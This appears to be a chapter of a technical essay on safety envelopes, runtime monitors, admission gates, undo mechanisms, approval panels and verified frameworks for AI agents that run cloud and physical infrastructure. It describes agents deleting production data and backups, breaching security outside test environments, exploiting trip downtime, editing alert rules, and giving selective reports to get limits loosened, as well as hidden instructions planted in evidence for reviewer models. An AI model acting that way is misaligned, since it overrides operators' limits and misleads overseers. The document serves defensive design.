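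## Whether a safe envelope can be specified for digital infrastructure

The building managers in the Trane trials could express their requirements as 83 limits on settings and sensor readings. Nobody has a comparable list for a cloud service. An AI agent that runs one can delete a folder, change who may read a file or redirect a million customers' traffic, and no sensor reading shows whether it should have done so. A sceptic could conclude that engineers can't specify a safe envelope for such an agent.

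### The case against a complete envelope

The sceptic's argument has four premises:

1. To guarantee safety from outside, engineers need a stated safe set, a model of what each command does, and a fallback that can restore safety.
2. In a cloud system, the harm a command does depends on what the data and machines mean to the people who use them. No sensor measures this, so engineers can't state the safe set.
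3. The harm also depends on connections between programs that nobody has recorded, so the model is incomplete.
4. Some actions are irreversible, so no fallback can restore safety after them.

If all four are true, no complete envelope exists.

A Simplex switch needs a safe set, a model and a fallback, because its proof uses all three. Weaker guarantees can require less. A rule that blocks every deletion needs no fallback, because a blocked deletion leaves nothing to recover from. An envelope also doesn't have to include the whole safe set. Hobbs and colleagues' ellipse left out some recoverable states and was still valid. Similarly, an agent confined to a short list of harmless commands would be safe, though it might not be able to do its job.

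The premise about meaning is stronger. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free disk space and finds a backup folder called "active". It takes the name to mean that the backups are still being compiled and deletes them, but they were the database's only active restore points. The command was valid, the agent had permission, and the same command in another folder would have been routine housekeeping. But someone knew what the folder was for, and if that person had labelled it as protected, a simple rule could have blocked the deletion. An envelope can therefore take account of meaning through labels, as long as people apply them correctly and the agent can't change them.

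Labels don't help with connections that nobody knows about. Suppose an agent deletes a server to save money because it has had no traffic for three weeks, and it turns out that the server ran the payroll once a month. No engineer could have written a rule about that connection, but one could have required the agent to disconnect any server for 40 days before deleting it. The payroll would then fail while the server still existed, and someone could reconnect it. The model of the system would be just as incomplete, but the company would have a late payroll instead of a lost program.

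In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) list sent emails, financial transactions and deleted production records as examples of irreversible actions. They point out that no existing operating-system abstraction sorts operations into reversible, compensable and irreversible, or requires higher authorisation for the irreversible ones. A compensable action is one that a later action can offset, such as a wrong charge followed by a refund. Deletion is often irreversible only because of how the storage works, and a delay before the data are erased makes it reversible until the delay ends. A mail server can likewise hold outgoing messages for an hour, but nobody can recall a message after it has left the server.

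The argument shows that a complete safe envelope can't be specified, but not how much harm an incomplete one could prevent. That depends partly on what a monitor can enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some limits on monitors apply no matter how carefully engineers write the rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has information about the program's steps so far, but not about later steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only **safety properties**, which are rules that some identifiable bad event never happens.

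One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program does so, and then halts the program if it tries to send a message. A rule that at least six of nine servers must stay in service works similarly. The monitor counts the servers in service and blocks any command that would leave fewer than six running.

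A rule that every server an agent takes out of service must eventually return is not a safety property, because a monitor can never establish that the agent has broken it. A server that has been out for an hour, or even a year, may still return, so the monitor never has grounds to halt the agent. With a ten-minute deadline, the monitor could identify a violation but still couldn't prevent one. As Schneider points out for a similar rule about waiting times, time keeps passing after a program is halted. The six-server rule has a related weakness, because the monitor can block the agent's commands but can't stop a server from breaking down by itself.

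A runtime monitor also cannot enforce secrecy exactly, but for a different reason. Suppose an agent must reveal nothing about staff salaries, and it reports that a backup finished at 02:14. The report is harmless unless the agent chose the minute to encode somebody's pay. Checking this requires comparing the report with what the agent would have reported if the salaries had been different, but the monitor observes only what happened. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all messages after the agent opens the salary file, but this blocks the harmless ones too.

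*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can withhold commands and insert its own than if it can only halt the agent. Suppose every batch of changes must end with an audit record. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce this, because every batch breaks the rule until its record arrives. A monitor that can edit commands holds the changes back while reporting to the agent that they have been made, and releases them when the record arrives. If the record never arrives, none of the changes take effect. Database transactions use the same idea.

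Even this monitor can't enforce eventual recovery in general. Suppose the agent takes server A out of service, then server B, then returns A, takes out C, returns B, and continues like this forever. Every server returns, but after the start they are never all in service at once. A monitor that held the commands until all the servers were in service would never release them. This monitor can't enforce secrecy either, because it also observes only one course of events.

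Withholding also has a practical limit. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't simulate sending an email and then wait for the reply. Much operations work has the same limit. An agent that restarts a server has to see whether it comes back, so the monitor must let the restart happen and can only reverse a bad change afterward.

All these results assume that the monitor sees every relevant action and is protected from tampering by the program. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, "some obvious and others buried deep", and that the rule's author must identify them all. A rule that covers only email wouldn't stop an agent with a command line from sending a message by uploading a file, posting in a chat channel or editing a shared document.

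### Rules that cover part of the problem

Engineers can still write rules that each prevent one kind of harm, without a model of the whole service. The examples below are invented.

| Rule | Example | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Typed operations | The agent may request "restart server" but can't write free-form commands | A permitted request for the wrong server |
| Permission boundary | The agent can never delete backups, even if someone grants it more rights | Misuse of the rights it has |
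| Admission policy | No database may accept connections from the whole internet | Harm that the rule's author didn't foresee |
| Capacity floor | At least six of nine servers stay in service | Six healthy servers that give wrong answers |
| Deletion delay | Deleted data stays recoverable for three days | A loss that people notice on day four |
| Undo | A change that makes things worse is reversed automatically | Sent emails, payments and leaks |

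An **admission policy** is a check that the control plane runs on every requested change before accepting it. The check can depend on the content of the request as well as on who made it. He and Yu argue that fixed policies lack the context needed to identify a disproportionate repair. In another of their examples, an agent tries to fix a database connection fault by opening the database to the entire internet. This example seems weaker than the one about the backup folder, because a rule against exposing any database to the whole internet requires no information about the incident, and few companies would need an exception.

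Schneider's work also supports building an envelope one rule at a time. Halting monitors that run together enforce all their rules at once, so engineers can add a rule after each incident without rewriting the others. However, added rules leave the agent able to do less, and in a live service a refusal can itself do harm. For example, if attackers have taken over four of the nine servers, the capacity floor will stop the agent from disconnecting all four.

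### Checking a request before it runs

*Sovereign Agentic Loops*, a design that He and Yu (2026) tested in a prototype, combines typed operations with admission policies. The agent holds no credentials for the cloud service. Each change goes through four steps:

1. The agent submits a structured request that names an action, a target, any parameters and a reason.
2. Fixed rules compare the request with the true state of the system. They might limit the destruction of production machines, for instance.
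3. A consistency check compares the reason with current measurements. If the agent wants to remove a server because its processor is overloaded, and the load is 15%, the request fails.
4. If the request passes, the control plane creates a short-lived credential for that action and carries it out. If any check can't finish, the control plane refuses the request.

He and Yu tested the design on 10,000 simulated requests, of which 2,500 were unsafe. The fixed rules blocked 2,325 of the unsafe requests, and the consistency check blocked the other 175. The median delay was 12.4 milliseconds. If future unsafe requests came from the same source, blocking all 2,500 would imply, at 95% confidence, that less than about 0.12% would get through. But He and Yu assembled the test set themselves, and a real agent will make requests they didn't think of.

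Their guarantee depends on every change going through the gate, which the operator can arrange by keeping all the credentials there. It also depends on the gate having enough information to judge whether a request is safe, and the sceptic denies that it does. The agent in the backup example could truthfully have given "the disk is 95% full" as its reason, and the consistency check would have passed the request. Only a fixed rule covering the folder could have saved the restore points.

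### Undoing changes that make things worse

Another approach is to let the agent try a repair and reverse it if the system ends up in a worse state. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a group of language-model agents that repair cloud services this way. One agent detects faults, one diagnoses them, one carries out repairs and one undoes them. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

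They measure how bad the system's condition is with a severity score,

μ = *w*<sub>1</sub>*A* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*V* + *w*<sub>3</sub>*L*,

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments and *L* the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive numbers that the operator would choose. With weights of 1, 5 and 2, a service with three alerts, one broken commitment and two unhealthy machines scores 3 + 5 + 4 = 12. If the whole system is down, the score is infinite.

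Chen and colleagues call their safety rule **transactional no-regression**. Each attempted repair follows these steps:

1. The repair agent takes a lock, so that no other agent can change the system.
2. It records the system's state and severity.
3. It runs its commands, up to a maximum of 20.
4. It measures the severity again, and keeps the changes if the score is no higher than before.
5. If the score is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the most recent.

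In one of the paper's worked examples, an upgrade raises the severity from 15 to 22 while the service is stopped and then lowers it to 11, so the undo agent keeps the changes. In another, the upgrade installs a faulty version and the severity ends at 30, so the agent returns it to 15. A monitor that intervened as soon as the severity rose would have blocked both upgrades, including the one that worked.

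The proof is by induction, like the one for the Simplex switch. Every repair either leaves the severity no higher than it was before the repair or restores the old state. The severity between repairs therefore never exceeds its value when the agents first detected the fault.

The proof also assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents are only reading. In a real service, a disk may fail during that time and raise the severity, so the guarantee covers only harm done by the agents. The guarantee also applies only between repairs. Chen and colleagues call the rise to 30 "hidden" because the other agents don't see it, but customers would experience it until the undo finished.

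The guarantee depends most on exact undo. STRATUS blocks any command that cannot be undone, or replaces it with a reversible one. For example, if the agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead. Kubernetes, widely used software for managing cloud services, makes undo easier because engineers describe the state they want and the software works towards it. To reverse a change, the undo agent restores the earlier description.

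Undo works well for settings but is harder for customers' data, which keep changing during the repair. If a faulty upgrade corrupts orders for five minutes, restoring the old settings doesn't correct those orders, and restoring an old copy of the database loses them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo for every kind of change remains a practical challenge, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

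The severity score also doesn't reflect anything the operator doesn't monitor. If an agent deletes a database's only restore points, no alert sounds, the service meets its commitments and every machine stays healthy, so the score doesn't change and the deletion isn't undone. STRATUS might still save the data by turning the deletion into a move, provided it recognises the command as a deletion. An agent that could edit the alert rules could lower the score by removing alerts, so those rules need to be outside its permissions.

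In tests on two sets of simulated cloud faults, AIOpsLab and ITBench, STRATUS had at least 1.5 times the repair success rate of the best earlier agents, whether it ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3, all now old models. Chen and colleagues credit much of the gain to the agent's freedom to undo a failed repair and try another, which is a good argument for undo even on performance grounds alone. But the success rate measures how often the agents fixed the fault, and is little evidence of how much damage undo prevented. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of published research, likens transactional no-regression to a rollback mechanism and finds that the evidence for such practices in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

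### Asking other models for approval

He and Yu designed their quorum for commands like the backup deletion, which fixed rules permit and ordinary monitoring would miss. The agent submits its proposed change and the evidence it used. The control plane sends both to a panel of other AI agents, which can read but can't change anything. These agents use different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. Riskier changes need stronger agreement, and some roles have a veto. A separate gate makes the change only after verifying the votes.

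In tests on 500 invented but realistic scenarios, a single AI reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. The median delay ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. These figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where an operator would most want a second opinion.

The improvement depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each approve 18.5% of unsafe changes, and all three must agree. If their mistakes are independent, the three together will approve about 0.6% of unsafe changes. If all three make half of their mistakes on the same changes, they will approve more than 9%. He and Yu expect shared mistakes because language models have similar training data. They estimate the overlap from past decisions. They also warn that an attacker could hide instructions in the evidence, which every reviewer has to read.

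A panel of this kind is a useful filter, but it doesn't create an envelope as earlier sections use the term. He and Yu say they are not trying to prove that a change is safe. An operator should therefore keep fixed rules that the panel can't override, so that a wrong approval can't lead to the backups being deleted.

### Repairing a network in stages

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), who works on networking at Microsoft Azure, describes agents that repair network equipment at a major cloud provider. One agent classifies the incident, and another writes a plan that includes tests for success and conditions for giving up. Before a repair, the system works out which customers a failed repair would affect. It also checks that the rest of the network could run without the device, and that no other repair in progress would make the loss worse. If the possible damage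 is above a set threshold, a person has to decide whether to go ahead.

An agent then saves the device's settings, makes the changes one at a time and checks the result of each. Another agent watches the device for a set period afterwards and restores the old settings if the device's health gets worse. The agents earn autonomy separately for each category of incident, first giving advice, then acting with a person's approval, and later acting alone. If they fail too often in one category, they automatically lose some of that autonomy.

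The redundancy check is close to a real safe set. A network's operator has a map of its devices and links, so software can calculate whether traffic will still get through with one router out of service. Most of a cloud service is mapped far less completely, and the method may not transfer to interconnected customer databases, though Malik thinks the general design would carry over to computing and storage.

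Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood incidents by themselves, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of their repairs were unnecessary, and none of those affected customers. These are an employee's figures for a system in use, and they don't include the number of incidents. That number matters because no harm in 50 unnecessary repairs would be consistent with a true rate of harm of up to about 6%, while no harm in 50,000 would put the rate below about 0.006%.

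### Four outages and the rules that would have stopped them

The right rule is easy to name after an accident, so a fairer test is whether engineers could have written it without foreseeing the particular fault. In four well-known outages they could have, although in two of them the operator already had a check that failed.

In December 2025, an AI agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS) reportedly deleted and recreated an environment, which interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the access controls and not the AI. A permission boundary that stopped agents from deleting production environments would have prevented the outage, or at least required a second person to approve the deletion. Anyone could have written that rule beforehand, because it needs only a label marking which environments are in production. Amazon is therefore right that access control was the remedy, but the agent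 also showed poor judgement in choosing such a drastic repair, and a company that gives an agent broad permissions is relying on its judgement.

PocketOS, a small software company, lost a production database and its backups in April 2026. Its founder, the only source for the timing, said an AI agent deleted them in nine seconds. No person could have intervened in that time, and a rate limit would not have helped if the deletion took only one or two commands. A three-day delay on deletions would have saved the data, as would backups that the agent's credentials could not delete. Both safeguards are old advice, and they would work regardless of why the agent deleted the data or how quickly.

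Facebook says its outage of 4 October 2021, which involved no AI agent, began when engineers ran a command to assess the capacity of the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. A tool meant to catch such mistakes had a bug and let the command through. The servers that tell the rest of the internet where to find Facebook were designed to withdraw from the internet when they couldn't reach a data centre. They all did, and Facebook's services were down for about six hours. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person because their normal tools needed the same network.

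A capacity floor, which forbids any command that would cut the last link between data centres, would have stopped the Facebook outage. Facebook evidently had something like it, so the difficulty was enforcing the rule rather than specifying it. A timed undo would have been a good second layer. Some network devices can restore their old settings unless an engineer confirms a change within, say, ten minutes. After the links went down, no confirmation could have arrived, so the devices would have reconnected themselves. This works even if the tool that checks commands has a bug, because the timer runs on the device.

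AWS had a larger outage in October 2025, which also did not involve an AI agent. Several copies of an automatic program maintained the list of internet addresses for DynamoDB, Amazon's database service. Before applying a new list, each copy checked that the list was newer than the one in use. One copy ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it acted, and it replaced a newer list with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list during a routine clean-up. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and staff had to restore them by hand.

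Two rules would have helped. The first is that the database must compare the versions at the moment of writing, so that nothing can change between the check and the write. Programmers have used this technique for decades, but they have to notice that they need it. The second is that the address list for a running service must never be empty. This rule is cruder but probably better, because an engineer could have written it without foreseeing that two copies of the program would interfere with each other.

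A check is more likely to be out of date when the review is slow. He and Yu's panel can take four seconds to approve a change, and a human reviewer may take an hour. He and Yu tie each vote to a numbered version of the system's state, so the gate can reject an approval if the state has changed since the review.

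## What these layers can and cannot prevent when the controller is a capable agent

A three-day delay on deletions works the same way whether an engineer, a broken script or an AI agent requests the deletion. The same is true of a Simplex switch or a safety filter, because its proof does not depend on how the primary controller chooses its commands. If such proofs apply to agents, an operator might not need to know how clever an agent is or what its goals are.

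### A proof that covers every controller

As long as the plant matches its model, a highly capable controller is no more able to defeat a verified switch or filter than one that sends random commands, because the proof covers the worst command either could send.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply this argument to AI agents. An agent acts through a framework, ordinary software that turns the language model's output into actions such as reading a log or restarting a server. Moon and Varshney verify the framework and treat the AI as a procedure that may return any action on the framework's list, at any time and for any reason. Their proof has three steps:

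1. Define an abstract machine and prove that none of its steps breaks the safety policy, whatever action it receives.
2. Show that every step of the real framework matches a step of the abstract machine, in a way that preserves the policy.
3. Conclude by induction that the real framework never breaks the policy.

Suppose the policy forbids deleting any backup less than 30 days old. The proof must then show that the framework blocks such a deletion in every state it can reach, so the guarantee still holds if someone replaces the language model with a far more capable one. Moon and Varshney's proof covers PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework. Most companies use larger ones, which would take more work to verify.

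The guarantee depends on **effect exclusivity**, the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the framework's list of actions. A bug in the operating system could break this assumption, so the paper recommends also confining the whole program in a sandbox. A relief valve opens no matter what software the site's computers are running, whereas a verified framework is itself software and depends on those computers running it correctly. The paper's comparison of its method to control rods and relief valves is therefore too generous.

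### Three kinds of controller

Whether the assumptions hold depends partly on the controller. A **faulty controller** makes mistakes at random. In the data hall, a corrupted reading might cause it to request 30 °C water.

A **limit-seeking controller** works as designed and pursues its goal as hard as the limits allow. It might keep the hall at 26.9 °C all summer because that uses the least electricity. It will tend to find every place where the limits are too loose, even though it isn't trying to escape them.

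A **circumventing controller** treats a limit as an obstacle to its task. An agent told to cut the electricity bill by 20% might find that the 22 °C cap on water temperature prevents this, and try to get the cap changed. It need not be hostile or want power for its own sake. An engineer who props open a fire door to move equipment faster does much the same thing.

At a security conference in 2026, OpenAI described how its agents had acted outside their test environment and caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hochstein, an engineer, comments that people would call a colleague unreasonable for breaking through the company's own security to finish a job. He expects agents to become harder to predict as they become more capable. That is one engineer's opinion, but an operator who gives an agent broad permissions should plan for circumvention as well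 as mistakes.

### Why failure rates do not carry over

Engineers usually estimate a safety device's failure rate from faults unrelated to the controller's goals. Process engineers multiply independent failure rates, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests doing the same, for example when several AI models look for malicious inputs.

Such figures are misleading for a limit-seeking controller because it doesn't choose its commands at random. Suppose a filter wrongly passes one combination of cooling settings in 10,000. A controller that picked a combination at random every five minutes would pick a wrongly passed one about every 35 days. But if the controller compares 100,000 combinations in each cycle, as the one in the Trane trials could, the filter will wrongly pass about ten of them. Since warmer water costs less, those ten are likely to be among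 the cheapest, so a controller that picks the cheapest combination could choose one of them in almost every cycle.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same problem for any measure that stands in for what people want. The measure may be reliable in ordinary use but fail once a system optimises for it. They therefore want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which removes the pressure to optimise further. An operator can similarly give the controller a goal it can fully meet, such as keeping the cooling load below 900 kilowatts instead of minimising it.

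With a circumventing controller, even the timing of demands is no longer random. Suppose a trip works perfectly except during the one week a year when staff take it out of service. A random demand has about a 2% chance of arriving in that week. If the relief valve behind the trip fails once in 100 demands, both layers will fail in about one demand in 5,200. But an agent that has learned that trips interrupt its work, and can read the maintenance calendar, might schedule its hottest runs for that week. Only the relief valve would then protect the plant, and one demand in 100 would cause an accident. As in the Triton attack, the demand and the missing protection are linked, although here the agent never touches the trip.

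A trial period is not conclusive either. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users found ways around ChatGPT's precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also warn that a system might recognise a test and behave differently in it. A year without incidents is good evidence about random faults, but much weaker evidence about an agent that has not yet had a reason to work around a limit.

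### How harm gets past

Runtime assurance may not prevent harm that comes from a variable nobody limited. Suppose a data hall has limits on temperature and humidity but none on water use. The controller switches to evaporative cooling to save electricity, and during a drought it draws so much water that the pressure drops in nearby streets. The runtime assurance proof still holds because it doesn't cover water use. Engineers can reduce this risk by capping everything the plant takes from its surroundings, including quantities they don't expect the controller to affect.

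**The agent may be able to cause the same harm through an action the limit doesn't cover.** A cap on restart commands doesn't prevent excessive restarts if the agent can also edit a setting that makes servers restart themselves. The operator should put the limit on the outcome, such as the number of servers in service, and give the agent credentials for only one interface. The actions on that interface also need to be narrow, because a proof about the interface guarantees very little if one of them is "run any command".

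**Allowed actions add up**, whether they come from one agent or from a fleet sharing no common limit. Suppose an agent gives a reporting program access to one more database each week, each time for a sensible reason. After two years, anyone who breaks into that program can read about a hundred databases. A limit on the total would prevent this. Moon and Varshney's policies can include a rule that no program may read more than ten databases, because they can refer to the state of the system as well as the latest action.

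**The measurement is wrong.** If the hall's only thermometer is by the door, a limit-seeking controller may learn to run the nearest fan fast and the others slowly. The thermometer then reads 24 °C while the far racks are at 31 °C. Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor errors carry over into the models that later reasoning depends on, and recommend that components report "unknown" when they are unsure. Reporting "unknown" wouldn't help here, because the thermometer is working. A few extra thermometers whose readings the controller never receives would reveal the problem, since it can't learn to favour the areas around them.

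**Someone changes the limit.** Suppose an agent reports that a trip has interrupted service four times this month and recommends raising its threshold by 3 °C. The report is true but omits that the agent was running the hall close to the threshold each time. A tired engineer approves the change. Moon and Varshney exclude the truthfulness of an agent's output from their guarantee, so a verified framework would pass this message on. The person who approves a change to a limit should have evidence that the agent neither wrote nor selected, and should not be the person waiting for service to resume.

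**A safety shutdown can itself cause harm.** A pumping station shuts down when its pressure gets too high, to protect the pipes. A controller that keeps the pressure just below that point could trigger three shutdowns on a hot afternoon and leave a hospital without water, even though the pipes were never in danger. Where people depend on the plant, continued supply has to be one of the limits, and a fallback that reduces the flow should act well before a shutdown is triggered.

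### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose **guaranteed safe AI**, an approach that would extend mathematical guarantees to advanced AI systems in general. It has three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. An engineer who verifies a Simplex switch uses the same parts, with a model of the plant as the world model and the constraint set as the specification.

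One example is a data centre that runs programs for many customers. The specification covers each customer's agreed share of computing, legal caps on computing and protection against break-ins. The world model covers isolation between customers, resource allocation and hardware security. Modelling these is more manageable than modelling everything the customers' programs might do.

The world model can be wrong, and they give a simple way to allow for this. If the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, a property proved in the model holds in reality over *n* steps with a probability of at least

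(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A data hall controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps a year. The guarantee for a whole year is 90% if ε is one in a million, but only 35% if ε is one in 100,000. The bound on ε must also hold in the states the controller chooses, and a limit-seeking controller may spend much of its time in states where the model is least accurate.

Their design therefore includes a monitor that checks whether the world still behaves as the model predicts. If it doesn't, a trustworthy backup system takes over and brings the plant to a safe state. This check supplements the usual Simplex switch, which acts when the plant nears its limit. For example, a hall that warms twice as fast as predicted would trigger the backup even at 22 °C. They also suggest authorising an AI system for a limited period, after which it stops or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification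 again.

### The UK programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put these ideas into practice through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to run AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

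The programme changed its plan because AI progressed faster than it had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that he had stopped the part that would develop specialised AI because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the same skills. The programme later cancelled its planned second round of projects on AI in physical systems, though the first-round projects continued. ARIA says the original case for the physical-systems projects assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that events had disproved this.

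In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from machine learning to tools that help AI agents produce verified software, with cybersecurity as the first application. Certified combinations of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller remain a possible later use, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

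Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and other infrastructure now connected over the internet. Ammann cites an earlier US military programme, HACMS, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. A verified firewall would help runtime assurance by blocking routes around the guarded interface. However, operators most need evidence on whether an AI system can run a power grid within a certified envelope, and the firewall would not test that.

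### The critics and the replies

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool covered only software faults. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail even with perfect software.

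Dickson adds that the AI threats people fear most involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail. Someone would also have to show that the actual machine matches the one in the proof. This objection matters most for infrastructure. A proof based on the drawings of the Buncefield depot would have assumed a working emergency switch, but the real switch didn't work because its padlock was missing.

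A reader commenting on Dickson's post argues that Dickson attacks a more ambitious claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. They suggest, for example, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and proving this doesn't require simulating the human body. The reply works well for infrastructure, where many useful limits are narrow and a chiller is far easier to model than a person. Dickson also thinks it is worth verifying the code of AI systems that may run power plants and water treatment works, so the two sides disagree less about infrastructure than about AI in general.

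Dalrymple and colleagues answer the claim that the world is too complex to model by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, an accurate enough world model must be possible. This is less convincing, because a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, whereas an agent needs only one that works.

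Other critics also focus on the world model. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that the proposal moves the problem into the world model without solving it. He prefers examining specific threats directly, though he supports verification as one method among several. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) points out that a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic if the model is fundamentally wrong. A monitor that compares the model's predictions with observations can catch some of these errors, but not errors in anything it doesn't measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority and acknowledges that the world models it requires are still hard to build.

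A gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI and decides whether they may run faces a mathematical limit, even with a perfect world model. Pérez-Acle (2026) shows in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that no finite set of checkable rules can approve every program that never takes a forbidden action while rejecting all those that do. For example, a program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open a floodgate only if it finds one. That program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Limiting the program's running time makes the question answerable, but in the worst case the check takes about as long as running the program.

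In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs and is not typical of random ones. Here too, random tests reveal little about a controller that tries to get around its safeguards. The theorem is less damaging to infrastructure than it may seem, because an operator can refuse any program that the gatekeeper can't certify, as long as the necessary repairs get through. An interlock on the floodgate blocks a prohibited command when the program sends it, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Operators should therefore prefer agents that submit short lists of specific actions for approval over agents that submit whole programs.

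### The layers against each controller

The assumptions in this table accumulate from left to right, so a layer can stop a controller that tries to circumvent it only if all three hold.

| Layer and what it prevents | Faulty controller | Limit-seeking controller | Circumventing controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Command limit:** commands outside fixed bounds | The bounds are correct | The plant can tolerate commands at the bound all the time | The controller can't edit the bounds or reach the actuator another way |
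| **Safety filter or fallback:** leaving the safe set | The model and sensors are accurate enough | They are accurate at the edge of the set, where the plant will spend its time | The controller can't alter the sensors, the model or the switch |
| **Rate limit:** fast damage | People notice and respond in time | A second limit caps the total | One count covers every agent and every route |
| **Trip:** continued operation past a set point | The failure rate and demand rate match the design | Engineers have measured the new demand rate, and tripping is itself safe | The controller can't reprogram the trip or take advantage of its downtime |
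| **Mechanical device:** excess pressure, speed or current | Staff maintain it | Its size suits the new operating range | Nobody disables it on the controller's advice |
| **Permission boundary or verified interface:** actions outside the policy | The policy covers the dangerous actions | The permitted actions are safe in combination | Every effect passes through the boundary |
| **Human approval:** actions a person recognises as harmful | The reviewer has time and knowledge | The volume of requests stays manageable | The reviewer has evidence that the controller didn't supply |
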